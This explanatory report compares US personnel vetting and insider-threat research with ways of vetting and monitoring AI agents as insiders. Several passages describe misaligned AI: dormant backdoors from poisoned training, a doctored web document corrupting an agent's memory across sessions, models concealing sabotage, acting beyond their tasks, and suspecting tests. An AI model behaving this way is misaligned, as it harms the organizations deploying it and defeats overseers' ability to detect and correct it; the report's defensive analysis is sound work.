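# Vetting and Behavioral Warning Signs That Have No Counterpart in AI Models

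## How people are vetted and monitored, and how an AI model differs

Personnel vetting is how an organization decides whether it can trust a person with sensitive information, systems or places, and whether it can go on trusting that person later. Locks and passwords do little to stop someone who already has authorized access, whom security professionals call an insider. In *Defining Insider Threats*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) describes insider threat as the potential for an insider to use authorized access to an organization, or an understanding of it, to harm it, whether through malice or carelessness.

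Until recently every insider was a human being. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US Department of War now runs AI models on classified networks and that its GenAI.mil platform has reached more than 1.3 million users. The paper calls the risk from such models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk that human staff pose. That is fair as a description of the damage, since a leaked document does the same harm whoever leaked it, but the methods for finding a dangerous employee may not find a dangerous model. Official guidance has barely addressed this problem. The paper points out that most US definitions still refer to "a person". CISA revised its main insider-threat guide in 2026 for the first time since 2020, but according to SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), the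 new material on AI covers only people who use AI to deceive employees.

*We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a 2025 commentary by Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer for the British defence institute RUSI, proposes replacing "person" with "entity" in the definition of an insider. An insider is then a person or AI system that has legitimate access and can misuse it. A misaligned model is an AI model whose goals or dispositions lead it to act against the intentions of its developer (who trained it) or its deployer (who put it to work).

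### An employee, from job offer to re-checking

Suppose a US agency wants to hire a network administrator who will need access to classified systems. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide from the research organization RAND by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, divides the vetting into at most six steps. The agency first makes her a conditional offer and sponsors her for a clearance, which she cannot request for herself. At this point it has decided only that the job needs the access. She then fills in a long questionnaire about her life and gives her fingerprints, from which the agency learns who she is and which of her claims it will have to check.

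Quick searches of credit files, citizenship records and law enforcement databases then show the agency whether anything obvious rules her out. If nothing does, some agencies grant an interim clearance, so she may start work with real access before anyone has looked closely at her past.

In a clearance investigation, an investigator verifies the applicant's answers, collects records and, where the post requires it, interviews her and people who know her. Steve Kelly, a retired FBI special agent, described investigators who knock on neighbours' doors and sometimes go back to the applicant's eighteenth year (Kelly (2025), in *[Fireside Chat] Control & Computer Security*). The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most of this work, conducts over two million background investigations a year, according to DCSA's *Personnel Security*.

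The investigator examines a person's past for what it reveals about her character. *Frequently Asked Questions and Common Misperceptions*, by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, lists the relevant qualities as loyalty, character, trustworthiness and reliability. An adjudicator then decides, under thirteen published guidelines, whether she is eligible. The adjudicator weighs good and bad together and looks for patterns and evidence of change over time, so one old offence does not necessarily disqualify her. If she is found eligible, she still needs a job-related reason to see any particular file.

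Once she starts work, the agency turns from who she is to what she does with her access. Kelly assumes at this stage that the vetting may have failed and that a harmful insider is already in the building. Under the standards in the National Insider Threat Task Force's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), an agency must be able, on any classified network, to record keystrokes, capture screens, read the full content of email and chat, and keep copies of the files she handles. Analysts also set triggers, which are rules that raise an alert when a chosen event occurs. Switching off the audit log is a natural event to choose because it is suspicious no matter who does it.

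Most events are harder to interpret, because copying two hundred files in an evening might be routine for one administrator and very odd for another. Security teams therefore also build a behavioral baseline, a statistical description of what a user, group or system normally does. Drift is a change away from that baseline over time. User and entity behavior analytics (UEBA) software learns baselines for accounts and machines and scores departures from them. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026) describes a well-known weakness of UEBA: a user's normal behavior changes, so analysts who understand the organization have to keep retuning the model, and the alerts still include far more false positives than anyone can review.

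Personnel records help to sort the alerts, since a new assignment may explain a burst of late-night logins. They also contain performance reviews, disciplinary actions and planned job cuts, which the National Insider Threat Task Force values because they help to identify employees whose expectations the organization has not met.

The last step is to keep checking whether the person the adjudicator approved still meets the requirements. Agencies used to repeat the investigation every five to ten years. They now enrol everyone they have vetted in an automated system called continuous vetting. Walsh and colleagues explain that it checks databases in seven categories: terrorism, foreign travel, suspicious financial activity, criminal activity, credit, public records, and information specific to the agency. The administrator must also update her questionnaire every five years and report certain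 changes in her own life and worrying behavior by colleagues.

### A coding agent, from training to update

Suppose the agency gives part of the administrator's work to an AI coding agent, a language model connected to software that lets it read files, run commands and change code. Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because much of its documentation is public.

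The agent's history begins with training. The developer runs the model on enormous amounts of text and many practice tasks, and an automatic procedure adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the responses come closer to what the developer rewards. The weights determine how the model responds to any given input, and they contain whatever dispositions it has, good or bad. No programmer wrote those dispositions as rules, so, as RUSI's commentators observe, nobody can explain an AI system's behavior directly from its software code, any more than they can a person's.

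Before releasing a model, the developer runs pre-deployment evaluations, which are meant to establish what the model can do and how it behaves when it has the chance to misbehave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a public report on such tests, records no new concerning alignment properties. An earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.6, reports more mixed results. Misaligned behavior had increased in some areas, including the ability to conceal sabotage and a tendency to do too much unasked when operating a computer. Anthropic released the model because none of the increases was large enough to change its assessment, a decision more like adjudication than an exam with a pass mark.

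Testers may treat a model in ways that an employer could not treat the administrator. Kelly thought it would be highly unusual to run a sting on a randomly chosen employee. Investigators would first need reasonable suspicion and would have to worry about entrapment. Stings are also expensive, but Buck Shlegeris, who interviewed Kelly, said the expense is easier to justify for a model because one system goes on to do so much work.

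The model's weights stop changing at release. In ordinary commercial use, the model does not learn from its work as the administrator does, and a disposition present in the weights at release remains unchanged months later. The model's conduct can still vary a great deal, because the same weights produce different responses to different inputs.

The developer or a cloud provider then runs many copies of the model at once. Thousands of these copies, called instances, can work for different customers on different tasks, but they share the same weights and are not separate characters in the way that employees are. Shlegeris pointed out in the same conversation that an employer can quietly move one distrusted employee away from secrets, but catching one AI misbehaving gives the employer reason to suspect every copy, and it cannot easily dismiss them all.

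An instance usually carries little from one task to the next. According to Anthropic's documentation, each Claude Code session begins with a fresh context window, the text the model works from. Two things carry over between sessions: instruction files that people write for a project, and notes that the agent writes to itself based on corrections and preferences. Both load at the start of every conversation, but they act only as guidance. To guarantee that an action is blocked, an administrator has to configure the surrounding software. An agent with the same weights can therefore behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday because someone has edited a file or the notes have grown.

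Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 is dated May 28, and the card for its upgrade, Opus 5, appeared eight weeks later. A developer can put the new weights behind the same product overnight, while the permissions, instruction files and old notes may all stay the same. The human equivalent would be a different person taking over an administrator's badge, desk and notebook.

### Three origins of harm

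An always-misaligned model is one whose weights already contained an unwanted goal or disposition when it was first deployed. The misalignment may be dormant, producing no visible misconduct until some condition is met, such as a particular date or access to a particular system. The closest human equivalent is a spy who was ordered to take the job.

A person or an AI model can also be sound at first and change later. Kelly named several familiar causes in people, including relationship problems, money problems, and disgust at what the organization looks like from the inside. A model may change because the developer or deployer trains it further, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a report that the Department of War's own data has already been used in such training. Someone may also rewrite the model's instructions, or the text that accumulates over a long task may change its behavior in ways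 nobody planned.

Outsiders can turn a trustworthy employee or AI agent to bad ends. Intelligence services recruit employees, and attackers plant text where an agent will read it. In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) describes an agent that retrieves a doctored document in a routine web search. The document corrupts the agent's long-term memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. Chu found no published benchmark that tests for attacks that spread across sessions through stored memory, or for attacks whose payload sits in the weights or the training data. Chu was the only person who classified the 116 surveyed papers, so the finer counts are rough, though the finding of no benchmarks is less sensitive to classification errors.

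Carnegie Mellon University's *Insider Threat or Insider Risk* (2020) sorts insiders who commit espionage into volunteers, people recruited in place, and people dispatched. An outsider is behind both the recruited and the dispatched spy, but the dispatched spy was already disloyal on arrival. Likewise, a model whose training data an attacker poisoned before release is always-misaligned, regardless of who caused the misalignment. If an update replaces a sound model with a successor that has a bad disposition in its weights, the agency's logs may show a sudden change, even though the successor has always behaved that way.

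Organizations built their monitoring of people mainly to catch insiders who change and insiders whom outsiders recruit. Kelly also wants it to catch employees who "weren't aligned in the first place". Triggers on forbidden acts can do that, because they work the same way whatever the person's history. But most other monitoring detects change. Continuous vetting picks up new debts, new arrests and unexplained foreign travel. Personnel files show growing disappointment, which fits the pathway model of insider risk, in which a predisposed person comes under stress and moves by stages towards harm. UEBA compares a person's behavior with their own past behavior or with that of colleagues. Finding people who were disloyal from the start falls mainly to the investigator, who examines their past.

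Each of these methods takes something about its subject for granted.

| Human method | What it presupposes |
|---|---|
| Life history | Years of conduct before the job, which left records and witnesses, and a character stable enough for the past to predict the future |
| Grievance and stress | A person whom pressure can turn, and pressure that shows in finances, personnel files or behavior towards colleagues |
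| Personal baseline | An earlier period of honest work by the same person, under conditions steady enough for comparison |

People do not always satisfy these conditions either. A spy sent to infiltrate an organization has no honest period to measure, and may arrive with a clean record and no grievance. The human practice is also unproven as a standard for judging models. In the RUSI commentary, Martin and Mercer, who write from within the field, describe personnel security as a set of customs, many with little solid evidence behind them, and concede that practitioners struggle to identify valid signs that an employee is becoming a risk.

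## Case histories: what human insiders did before they caused harm

Most of what security staff know about warning signs comes from studies of insiders who were caught. Researchers reconstruct the months or years before the crime and ask what a supervisor or colleague could have noticed. They look for precursors, which are observable acts or events that come before the harm and could have given warning. The leading attempt to put precursors in order is the critical path. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, a 2015 article by Shaw and Sellers in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes how a troubled employee moves along this path and becomes dangerous.

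### The critical path, step by step

The path starts with predispositions, which are lasting traits or past events that make a person more likely to become a harmful insider. Shaw and Sellers include psychiatric disorders and alcoholism, difficulty getting along with others, a history of breaking rules, contacts with an adversary, and travel that might point to divided loyalties. Police arrested John Walker Jr. for burgling a gas station in 1955, and the judge let him choose between jail and enlistment. He later spied for the Soviet Union from inside the US Navy. Shaw and Sellers write that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. Even if they are right, this doesn't help an employer much, because they also accept that only a small minority of people with these predispositions ever commit such an act.

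Stressors, events that put pressure on a person, come next. Thomas Dolce, a civilian Army employee convicted of espionage, said in an interview that his mother had died suddenly and that his wife had been diagnosed with cancer about a year later. He did most of his spying during the three years of her illness. Everyone has such troubles at some time, but Shaw and Sellers argue that they weigh most heavily on people who already have a predisposition.

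Under stress, the employee begins to show concerning behaviors, such as quarrels, security violations, unreported foreign travel and financial misconduct. Jonathan Pollard, who spied for Israel, threatened to sue his supervisor and told colleagues lies about kidnapping and torture.

The fourth step is the employer's response. Managers may do nothing, because privacy rules keep information from them or because coworkers do not want to ruin a career. They may also overreact. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer whose company dismissed him for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said afterwards that he did it because security staff had treated him in a rude and humiliating way.

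Insiders usually prepare before the hostile act at the end of the path. They may do research, look for helpers, rehearse, or try to open files they have no reason to see, and someone may notice. Shaw and Sellers hold that the steps occur in roughly this order, that risk grows as they accumulate, and that good management can still take a person off the path.

One of Shaw and Sellers's case studies is Chelsea Manning, the Army intelligence analyst, then known as Bradley Manning, who gave WikiLeaks a huge amount of classified material in 2010. The predispositions they list are long-standing psychological difficulties, being bullied, once pulling a knife on her stepmother, and old connections with hackers. The stressors include divorce and alcoholism in the family, a forced move, failures at school, and lost jobs.

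The concerning behaviors began almost as soon as she joined the Army, and she was recommended for discharge during basic training. Later the Army reprimanded her for posting a YouTube video of the inside of a secure classified facility, and she reacted violently to counselling about her performance. The Army ignored a supervisor's advice to discharge her and a psychological recommendation not to deploy her. After a violent episode and a demotion, it took away her weapon but let her keep her access to classified systems. Before the leak, she offered the material to two news organizations and talked with hackers who knew about her grievances and her plans.

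The case fits the categories almost too well. Bullying appears as both a predisposition and a stressor, and a psychiatric problem counts as a predisposition if it predates the job but as a concerning behavior if it shows during the job. The categories are so broad that an investigator who already knows the outcome could find something to put in each of them for many people. The Army could have acted on just the video, the violence, and the warnings from its own staff.

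### Where the percentages come from

Shaw and Sellers support the path with several percentages, but the studies behind them are either weaker than the article suggests or not the ones it implies.

Shaw and Sellers report that 78 percent of insiders had at least one negative event at work, such as a poor review or trouble with colleagues, before they communicated with a foreign government, and 92 percent had had one by the time they handed over controlled or classified information. Both figures come from a preliminary analysis by Rhiannon Weaver of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. In 2010 she analyzed an insider database belonging to the Defense Intelligence Agency and CERT, the institute's computer-security program. Her manuscript is unpublished, and Shaw and Sellers do not give the number of cases.

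If the two numbers describe the same people, the gap between them means that about 14 percent had their first recorded bad event at work only after they had been in touch with the foreign government, so the event cannot have prompted the contact. The longer anyone stays in a job, spy or not, the more likely a bad review or a quarrel becomes.

Shaw and Sellers also attribute to the 2010 analysis the finding that 80 percent of offenders had already come to their organization's attention for concerning behavior. But the figure appears, with the same examples of lateness, truancy and arguments with coworkers, in a report the US Secret Service and CERT issued five years earlier. In that report, *Insider Threat Study*, Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues (2005) examined 49 incidents of computer sabotage in American critical infrastructure between 1996 and 2002. They found the cases in news reports,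 court databases and Secret Service files. For each one, they answered several hundred questions from the records, interviewed investigators and company representatives, and tried to trace the incident back from the damage to when the insider first thought of it.

Shaw and Sellers credit two more figures to research on the financial sector: planning was noticeable in 37 percent of attacks, and in 31 percent other people, most often coworkers, had specific information about the insider's plans or activities. The financial-sector report, *Insider Threat Study* (Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, 2004), covers 23 incidents involving 26 insiders at banks, credit unions and similar firms. But both percentages, and the same breakdown of who knew, appear in the sabotage report by Keeney and colleagues. The figures almost certainly describe saboteurs in general, since only 8 percent of the incidents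 in that report were in banking and finance.

This mistake matters because the two samples contain different crimes. Of the 23 financial incidents, 15 were fraud and only four were sabotage. Randazzo and colleagues describe two credit union employees who altered credit reports in exchange for payment. People like that need not be angry with anyone, and there may be no warning signs for their colleagues to notice.

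Shaw and Sellers write that dismissed employees committed more than 80 percent of the sabotage incidents against critical infrastructure systems. That is hard to reconcile with the sample of Keeney and colleagues, in which 41 percent of the saboteurs still worked for the organization. Employers had fired 48 percent of the rest, or a little over a quarter of the whole sample.

Still, the saboteurs do seem to have moved toward harm in steps. Keeney and colleagues found that 85 percent held a grievance before the incident and that 84 percent acted at least partly out of revenge. In 92 percent of cases, a particular event or series of events triggered the sabotage, most often the loss of the job. One company told a graphic artist who had built its website that it planned to suspend him for absenteeism. Later that day he connected to its network remotely and defaced the site.

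Revenge ranked near the top partly because of how the cases were chosen. Keeney and colleagues included only incidents in which the insider mainly wanted to sabotage the organization or hurt a particular person, and left out those in which the main motive was money or theft.

CERT researchers Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak (2008) later used 54 sabotage cases to build a system dynamics model, which represents how causes feed back into one another over time. The cases came from 150 insider crimes that the Secret Service and CERT had analyzed. Another version of the work, *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures*, uses 30 cases. Because the cases come from the same joint project, the later research adds detail to the earlier findings more than it independently confirms them.

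Spies are a separate group, and the Defense Department's Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC) is the main public collector of their histories. Its reviews of espionage by Americans go back to 1947. Shaw and Sellers cite a PERSEREC reference work for adjudicators in which 20 of 24 convicted US spies had difficulties with alcohol. Eleven were heavy drinkers and seven had convictions for drunk driving. Nine said they drank more while they were spying, so at least some of their drinking may have been a result of the crime rather than a warning of it.

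### The employees who did nothing

All these percentages describe only offenders. To know whether a bad review is a warning sign, an employer also needs to know how many people got one and went on working honestly. If even one honest employee in ten is sometimes late or quarrelsome, honest employees will vastly outnumber saboteurs on any list of the late and quarrelsome. Arrest records have the same problem. Keeney and colleagues found that 30 percent of the saboteurs, who were 96 percent male with an average age of 32, had a previous arrest. Without the arrest rate among similar men who sabotaged nothing, this figure does not show that an arrest predicts sabotage. A check of arrest records would also have raised no concern about the other 70 percent.

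Researchers can study only the insiders who were caught. Insiders who drink, quarrel or talk about their plans are presumably easier to catch, so the samples probably overstate how often insiders give warning. Keeney and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may not represent those that never reached the press, the courts or the Secret Service.

PERSEREC has examined whether employers could screen people for predispositions, the first step of the path. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) considers whether the Defense Department should give psychological tests to most or all applicants. It draws on a review of the unclassified research and interviews with nine experts on psychological assessment. It calls the evidence that predispositions are relevant "unequivocal" but concludes that screening on that scale would be premature.

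Traits such as narcissism recur in studies of insiders, but Baweja and colleagues found no single accepted profile of an attacker, and they expect the average link between any one trait and an attack to be small. Nobody has established how narcissistic or disagreeable a person must be before an employer should worry. Narcissism and introversion are common enough that a test for them would flag many harmless people. Much of the research rests on case studies, which cannot measure how strong the link is. PERSEREC's director, Eric Lang, describes the critical path as a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model.

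Baweja and colleagues cite research in which 24 to 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distorted their answers to look like better candidates, and they expect a malicious infiltrator to have an especially strong motive to do so. The experts wanted more screening only for the riskiest positions, and the report adds that a test at hiring is not enough because a person's risk changes over time.

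In a later overview, Shaw calls the path a useful heuristic that its developers never meant to be the definitive way to assess insider risk. More than 2,000 practitioners have trained on it, and experience in the field has led to new entries, including corporate mergers, the COVID-19 pandemic and immaturity. Each addition lets the path account for more past cases, but also makes it fit more people who will never do anything wrong.

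Shaw describes two scoring tools based on the path, one that takes about two hours for a new case and a shorter one that takes 20 minutes, and reports that their scores correlate closely. Tools built on the same list should agree, so the correlation does not show that a high score comes before an attack. His evidence on disgruntlement is more useful because it compares groups of employees. He defines disgruntlement as anger, blame and a sense of victimhood at levels significantly different from those of a person's peers, and cites studies in which it separated merely unhappy employees from those who had shown indicators of insider risk, although the outcome in those studies was risk indicators, not attacks.

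In a rival account, ordinary people also commit insider acts, and they come to do so in several ways. One employee ignores a security rule because it slows the work down. Another feels loyal both to an employer and to a political cause, and starts with small leaks before moving on to larger ones. Others intend the harm, whether for profit, for revenge or because they believe they are helping someone outside. The critical path presents Manning as a troubled soldier whom the Army mishandled, but under the rival account she may have decided that the public's claim to the documents outweighed her orders.

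The theory that insiders come to cause harm by multiple routes better explains the financial fraud cases, where a grievance is often irrelevant. It is no easier to test, because the evidence is again mostly known cases, and a theory with more routes can fit more of them. But it is easier to apply to AI, because an agent can break a rule to finish its task without having a disorder or a grudge.

### Ames, Hanssen and the infiltrator

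Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, had a history that should have made him easy to spot, and his drinking was visible to anyone around him. Shaw and Sellers note his severe alcohol problem, an extensive record of alcohol-related violations from before and after he joined the agency, and financial stress. He still passed polygraph examinations while he was spying. A polygraph measures bodily reactions, such as changes in pulse and sweating, on the theory that lying produces them.

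Robert Hanssen gave the FBI fewer warning signs. He spied for Moscow, with interruptions, for about two decades before his arrest in 2001, and routine monitoring did not stop him. In retrospect, Shaw and Sellers point to two generations of relatives involved in police corruption, which Hanssen said had "really lowered the bar" for him. They also report that he hacked into his supervisor's computer to get sensitive information. It would be unfair to refuse someone a career because of his relatives' conduct, but the hacking broke a rule regardless of his character or family.

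Unlike both of these men, Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba as an analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, may never have had an honest period in her job. According to Shaw and Sellers, she spent many summers in Puerto Rico, where her father was an outspoken advocate of independence. Cuban intelligence may have recruited her during a college year in Madrid, before her first jobs in a law firm and a social service agency. If it did, she was already hostile when the agency hired her. The concerning behaviors they list are that she left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis and alienated colleagues in her specialty, which loyal analysts also do.

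Martin and Mercer (2025), in *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk*, call this difference "timing". Timing is the phase in the relationship with the organization when the insider first develops a propensity to do harm, which may be before or after joining. It is one of five main variables in their proposed taxonomy of human and AI insiders. The other four are how deliberate the insider's acts are, how far an outsider directs them, how well the insider conceals them, and how much access the insider has. They also propose vulnerability to manipulation, the ability to act on physical objects, and accountability as additional variables.

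Martin and Mercer state that most known human insiders turned after joining and that deliberate infiltration is less common, but they give no percentage. They also point out that the best covert insiders may never be found. A successful infiltrator could well be among these, having a prepared story and no sudden change of heart for colleagues to notice. The true share of insiders who were hostile when hired could therefore be larger than the known share, by an unknown amount.

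Martin and Mercer see a direct parallel in AI systems, which may also acquire a propensity for harm before or after an organization deploys them. But the finding that most known human insiders started out loyal is no evidence that most misaligned models will become misaligned only after deployment. People presumably become disloyal after joining because careers last for decades and a lot can go wrong in that time. A model gets most of its dispositions in training, which usually ends before the deploying organization is involved.

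The infiltrator is therefore the nearest human parallel to an always-misaligned model, but the comparison probably makes such a model look easier to detect than it is. An infiltrator had a life before the job, and Montes's included a father with known politics and a year abroad. Infiltrators also usually have handlers whom they must contact, whereas a model that acquired a bad disposition by accident in training has none. An infiltrator has to keep up a pretence every working day, while a model with dormant misalignment may have nothing to hide until its trigger appears.

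### Precursors that need a human life, and precursors that need only conduct

The precursors in these histories can be sorted by what someone must have in order to show them.

| What the precursor needs | Examples from the cases |
|---|---|
| A body | Ames's drinking, psychiatric illness, the reactions that a polygraph measures |
| A family | The illness and deaths in Dolce's family, corruption among Hanssen's relatives |
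| Personal finances | The financial stress that helped to motivate Ames |
| A career | Bad reviews, demotion, suspension, dismissal, and resentment of them |
| A life before the job | Walker's arrest, Montes's travel, Manning's early contacts with hackers |
| Only conduct | Hanssen's intrusion, Manning's approaches to news organizations, sabotaged backups, hidden accounts, planted code |

Almost everything in the first two steps of the critical path falls in the upper rows, and a model cannot show it. That leaves conduct, and a single case often includes both kinds of sign. Keeney and colleagues describe a system administrator at a defense manufacturer who was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the company's critical software onto a single server, intimidated a coworker into giving him the only backup tapes, and planted a logic bomb, which is hidden code set to do damage later. After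 the company fired him for abusing his coworkers, the bomb deleted the last copy of the software. The company lost more than 10 million dollars and some 80 jobs. An AI agent with the same permissions could move the software, tamper with backups and plant the code, but it would have no shrinking role to resent and might be polite to the coworker.

Keeney and colleagues report that 58 percent of the saboteurs had told other people about negative feelings, a grievance or an interest in causing harm. Colleagues could learn something about a saboteur's lasting state of mind from such a message. A language model can easily write a resentful message, but it is unclear whether people could learn the same from it. Experimenters cannot answer that question from the human case files, but they can put models under pressure and see what follows.

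Signs that an insider was preparing an attack are harder to rely on than ordinary trouble at work, because saboteurs showed them less often and later. Keeney and colleagues found that 80 percent of saboteurs had drawn attention through behavior such as lateness, quarrels and poor work, while open preparation for the attack appeared in 47 percent of cases and technical preparation in 27 percent. In 60 percent of cases the insider compromised an account to carry out the attack, for instance by using a colleague's password or creating an unauthorized account. In 92 percent of those cases, there had been no sign of suspicious activity on the account before the first incident.

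These numbers may be too pessimistic for AI, because they record what people noticed in workplaces between 1996 and 2002, whereas an organization can log every command that an agent runs. But whoever reads the log has to know what to look for, and Martin and Mercer think that early signs, already hard to identify in people, are even harder to identify in an AI system. An agent that copies a set of backups may just be doing its job, whereas planting a logic bomb is clear evidence of wrongdoing.

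## Clearance records: what investigators examine and what a model's file can supply

*National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (Security Executive Agent Directive 4, 2017) sets out the thirteen guidelines that an adjudicator applies to an applicant's past. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets vetting policy for sensitive posts. Each guideline pairs a kind of record, such as a record of unpaid debt or of a foreign relative, with the reason it is supposed to matter. An agency vetting a model can take each reason in turn and ask whether any record of the model supports the same conclusion.

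### What investigators collect

The applicant supplies the first records on Standard Form 86, the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's *Questionnaire for National Security Positions* (2016). The form requires complete and truthful answers to every question, and false statements carry penalties. According to ClearanceJobs' *What type of information is requested on a security clearance application (SF-86)*, she reports her citizenship, homes, schools, jobs, family, associates and foreign travel, as well as any crimes, drug use, unpaid debts, some mental health treatment, incidents involving alcohol, and misuse of computers. According to DCSA's guide to the form, she should also give every name she has ever used and current contact details for relatives and "people who know you well".

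These details lead investigators to employers, relatives and friends who can contradict her. CIA applicants also take a polygraph, according to *Security Clearances Don't Determine Whom a President Can Trust*, a Homeland Security News Wire article by a former CIA and National Security Agency executive whose own clearance took about six months. The Government Accountability Office found that the fastest 90 percent of initial Top Secret clearances took 206 days on average as of early 2025, against a goal of 114.

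The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) estimates that about 80 percent of workers start before their vetting is finished, on a preliminary decision based on partial data such as a clean form, fingerprints and a few quick checks. The estimate is rough because only about half of the agencies supplied figures.

The adjudicator then applies the directive's whole-person concept. She considers how serious, recent and frequent the conduct was, how old the applicant was at the time, why he did it, and whether he has changed. She may grant access only if it is clearly consistent with the national interest, and she must resolve any doubt against the applicant. Concerns under a single guideline can be enough to refuse him. She can also approve someone despite a problem, on conditions such as extra monitoring or regular financial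 statements.

The process depends on applicants describing their lives honestly in the questionnaire. An applicant who lies or refuses to answer will normally fail, whatever the hidden fact is, because the lie is itself evidence of poor character.

### Continuous vetting in 2026

The government's vetting reform, Trusted Workforce 2.0, began in 2018 and is still unfinished. According to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026), agencies had enrolled 78 percent of the workforce in continuous vetting by the end of June 2026 and aim to enroll everyone by September 2028. DCSA scheduled 7,716 periodic reinvestigations in the first quarter of 2025 but only 73 in the second quarter of 2026, and at the end of June it stopped offering them, with a few exceptions. A new questionnaire is meant to replace three forms that agencies have used for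 over thirty years, but DCSA collected just over 300 copies that quarter. The council rated its progress on managing risk as "Poor" because delayed improvements limit the effectiveness of continuous vetting.

According to DCSA's *Continuous Vetting*, when an automated database check raises an alert, DCSA staff decide whether it is valid and worth pursuing. Investigators then gather the facts, and adjudicators may help the person fix the problem or may suspend or revoke the clearance. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) also lists commercial databases and vetting surveys among the program's sources.

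New and useful alerts are fairly rare. The trade article *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* puts them at about 1.13 per hundred enrolled people in the last quarter of 2025. But the totals are large because the program covers millions of people. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security handled more than 500,000 alerts in one recent quarter and classed 92 percent as low-risk and 2 percent, or about 10,000, as high-risk.

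People have to follow up on alerts, and the Performance Accountability Council's supplement shows that DCSA's pending follow-up cases rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in a single quarter. The supplement lists the agency's total backlog as over 152,000 cases, while the main report for the same quarter lists 121,000. Contractors complain that unresolved alerts keep employees from moving to new programs.

Continuous vetting works because banks, courts and border officers, for their own purposes, record what people do. A person cannot easily avoid leaving these records and does not control them. A model has no bank account and never crosses a border, so the agency that uses it would have to create any comparable records itself or get them from the developer.

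DCSA has begun to use AI in vetting. In Defense One's *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, the agency's Mark Nehmer describes giving AI "little tiny decisions" and passing the evidence to a human analyst. A model in that job could read intimate files about people's lives without a clearance of its own, because the directive covers only persons.

### What each guideline infers, and whether a model has an equivalent

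Three of the thirteen guidelines deal with allegiance, foreign influence and foreign preference. The directive states that there is "no positive test for allegiance", so adjudicators look for warning signs, such as support for sabotage or sympathy with people who commit it. With foreign ties, the concern is often vulnerability to pressure. Having a brother in Moscow may indicate nothing about an applicant's loyalty, but it gives a foreign government a way to pressure her.

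A model has no relatives, but anyone who can alter its training data, weights or updates could turn it against the agency, and some of those people may have relatives in Moscow. An agency can therefore ask who owns the developer, where its data contractors work, and whether it built the model on top of someone else's. The answers show who had the opportunity to tamper with the model, but not whether anyone did or what dispositions the model has.

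Dual citizenship does not disqualify an applicant unless it creates a real conflict or the applicant tries to conceal foreign involvement. An agency could treat a model with foreign origins the same way, since the agency can examine an origin that the developer discloses.

A fourth guideline covers outside work that creates a conflict of interest. A commercial model works for thousands of customers at once, which would be alarming in an employee. But its instances do not ordinarily learn from one another, so work for a foreign customer creates no conflict for the agency's instance unless the developer trains the model on that work.

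Five more guidelines cover money, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions and sexual behavior. Adjudicators read unpaid debts as a possible sign of poor self-control and as a motive, because someone who badly needs money may break the law to get it. Heavy drinking suggests poor impulse control. Sexual behavior matters mainly when it is criminal, reckless, or a secret that someone could use for blackmail. The case histories showed that such traits are weak predictors even in people.

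Nothing in a model supports the conclusions that investigators draw from an applicant's records, and a blank record should not count in its favour. An applicant with no debts has had years in which she could have run them up, so her clean credit file is mild evidence of self-control. A model's lack of debt is not, because it has never been able to borrow.

Unexplained affluence differs from the other items in the financial guideline because it is a security concern whatever the person's character. It may be the proceeds of a crime, including espionage. Aldrich Ames lived far beyond his visible means, and financial investigation helped catch him, as Graves recounts in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026). An AI agent can also hold things nobody can account for, such as passwords, computing time or permissions that no administrator granted. An agency could audit for these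 without making assumptions about the agent's motives.

The guidelines on personal conduct and criminal conduct assume that someone who has lied or broken rules is likely to do so again. A model also has past conduct, from its training, its tests and its work for other customers. In one respect this is better evidence than a person's past conduct, because a model with unchanged weights still has whatever disposition produced the earlier act. An adjudicator who reads about an applicant's theft ten years ago has to ask whether the applicant has changed. Misconduct by an instance of the model at a bank is evidence about the instance at the agency, provided that the two work under similar instructions.

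Most of the mitigating conditions therefore do not apply to a model. Adjudicators forgive old offences because people mature, get treatment or leave bad company. Retraining may remove a flaw from a model's weights, but it produces a different model, and someone has to check that the flaw is gone.

Honesty under questioning is harder to assess in a model. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders tool partly translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. Graves describes safety tests of Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 in which the tool's output pointed to a suspicion of being tested more often than the models' written answers did. A human applicant who concealed something relevant from an investigator would be in serious trouble. It is unclear whether a model's omission is deliberate in the same sense, and the translation may be wrong. Still, an agency should not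 put much weight on what a model writes about itself.

The last two guidelines, on handling protected information and using information technology, apply to AI models almost word for word. The disqualifying acts include storing secrets in an unauthorized place, opening files without a need to know, breaking into a system, and installing forbidden software. An agent with the right access can do all of these, and logs can record them. An adjudicator infers future mishandling from past mishandling, without needing information about family, finances or childhood.

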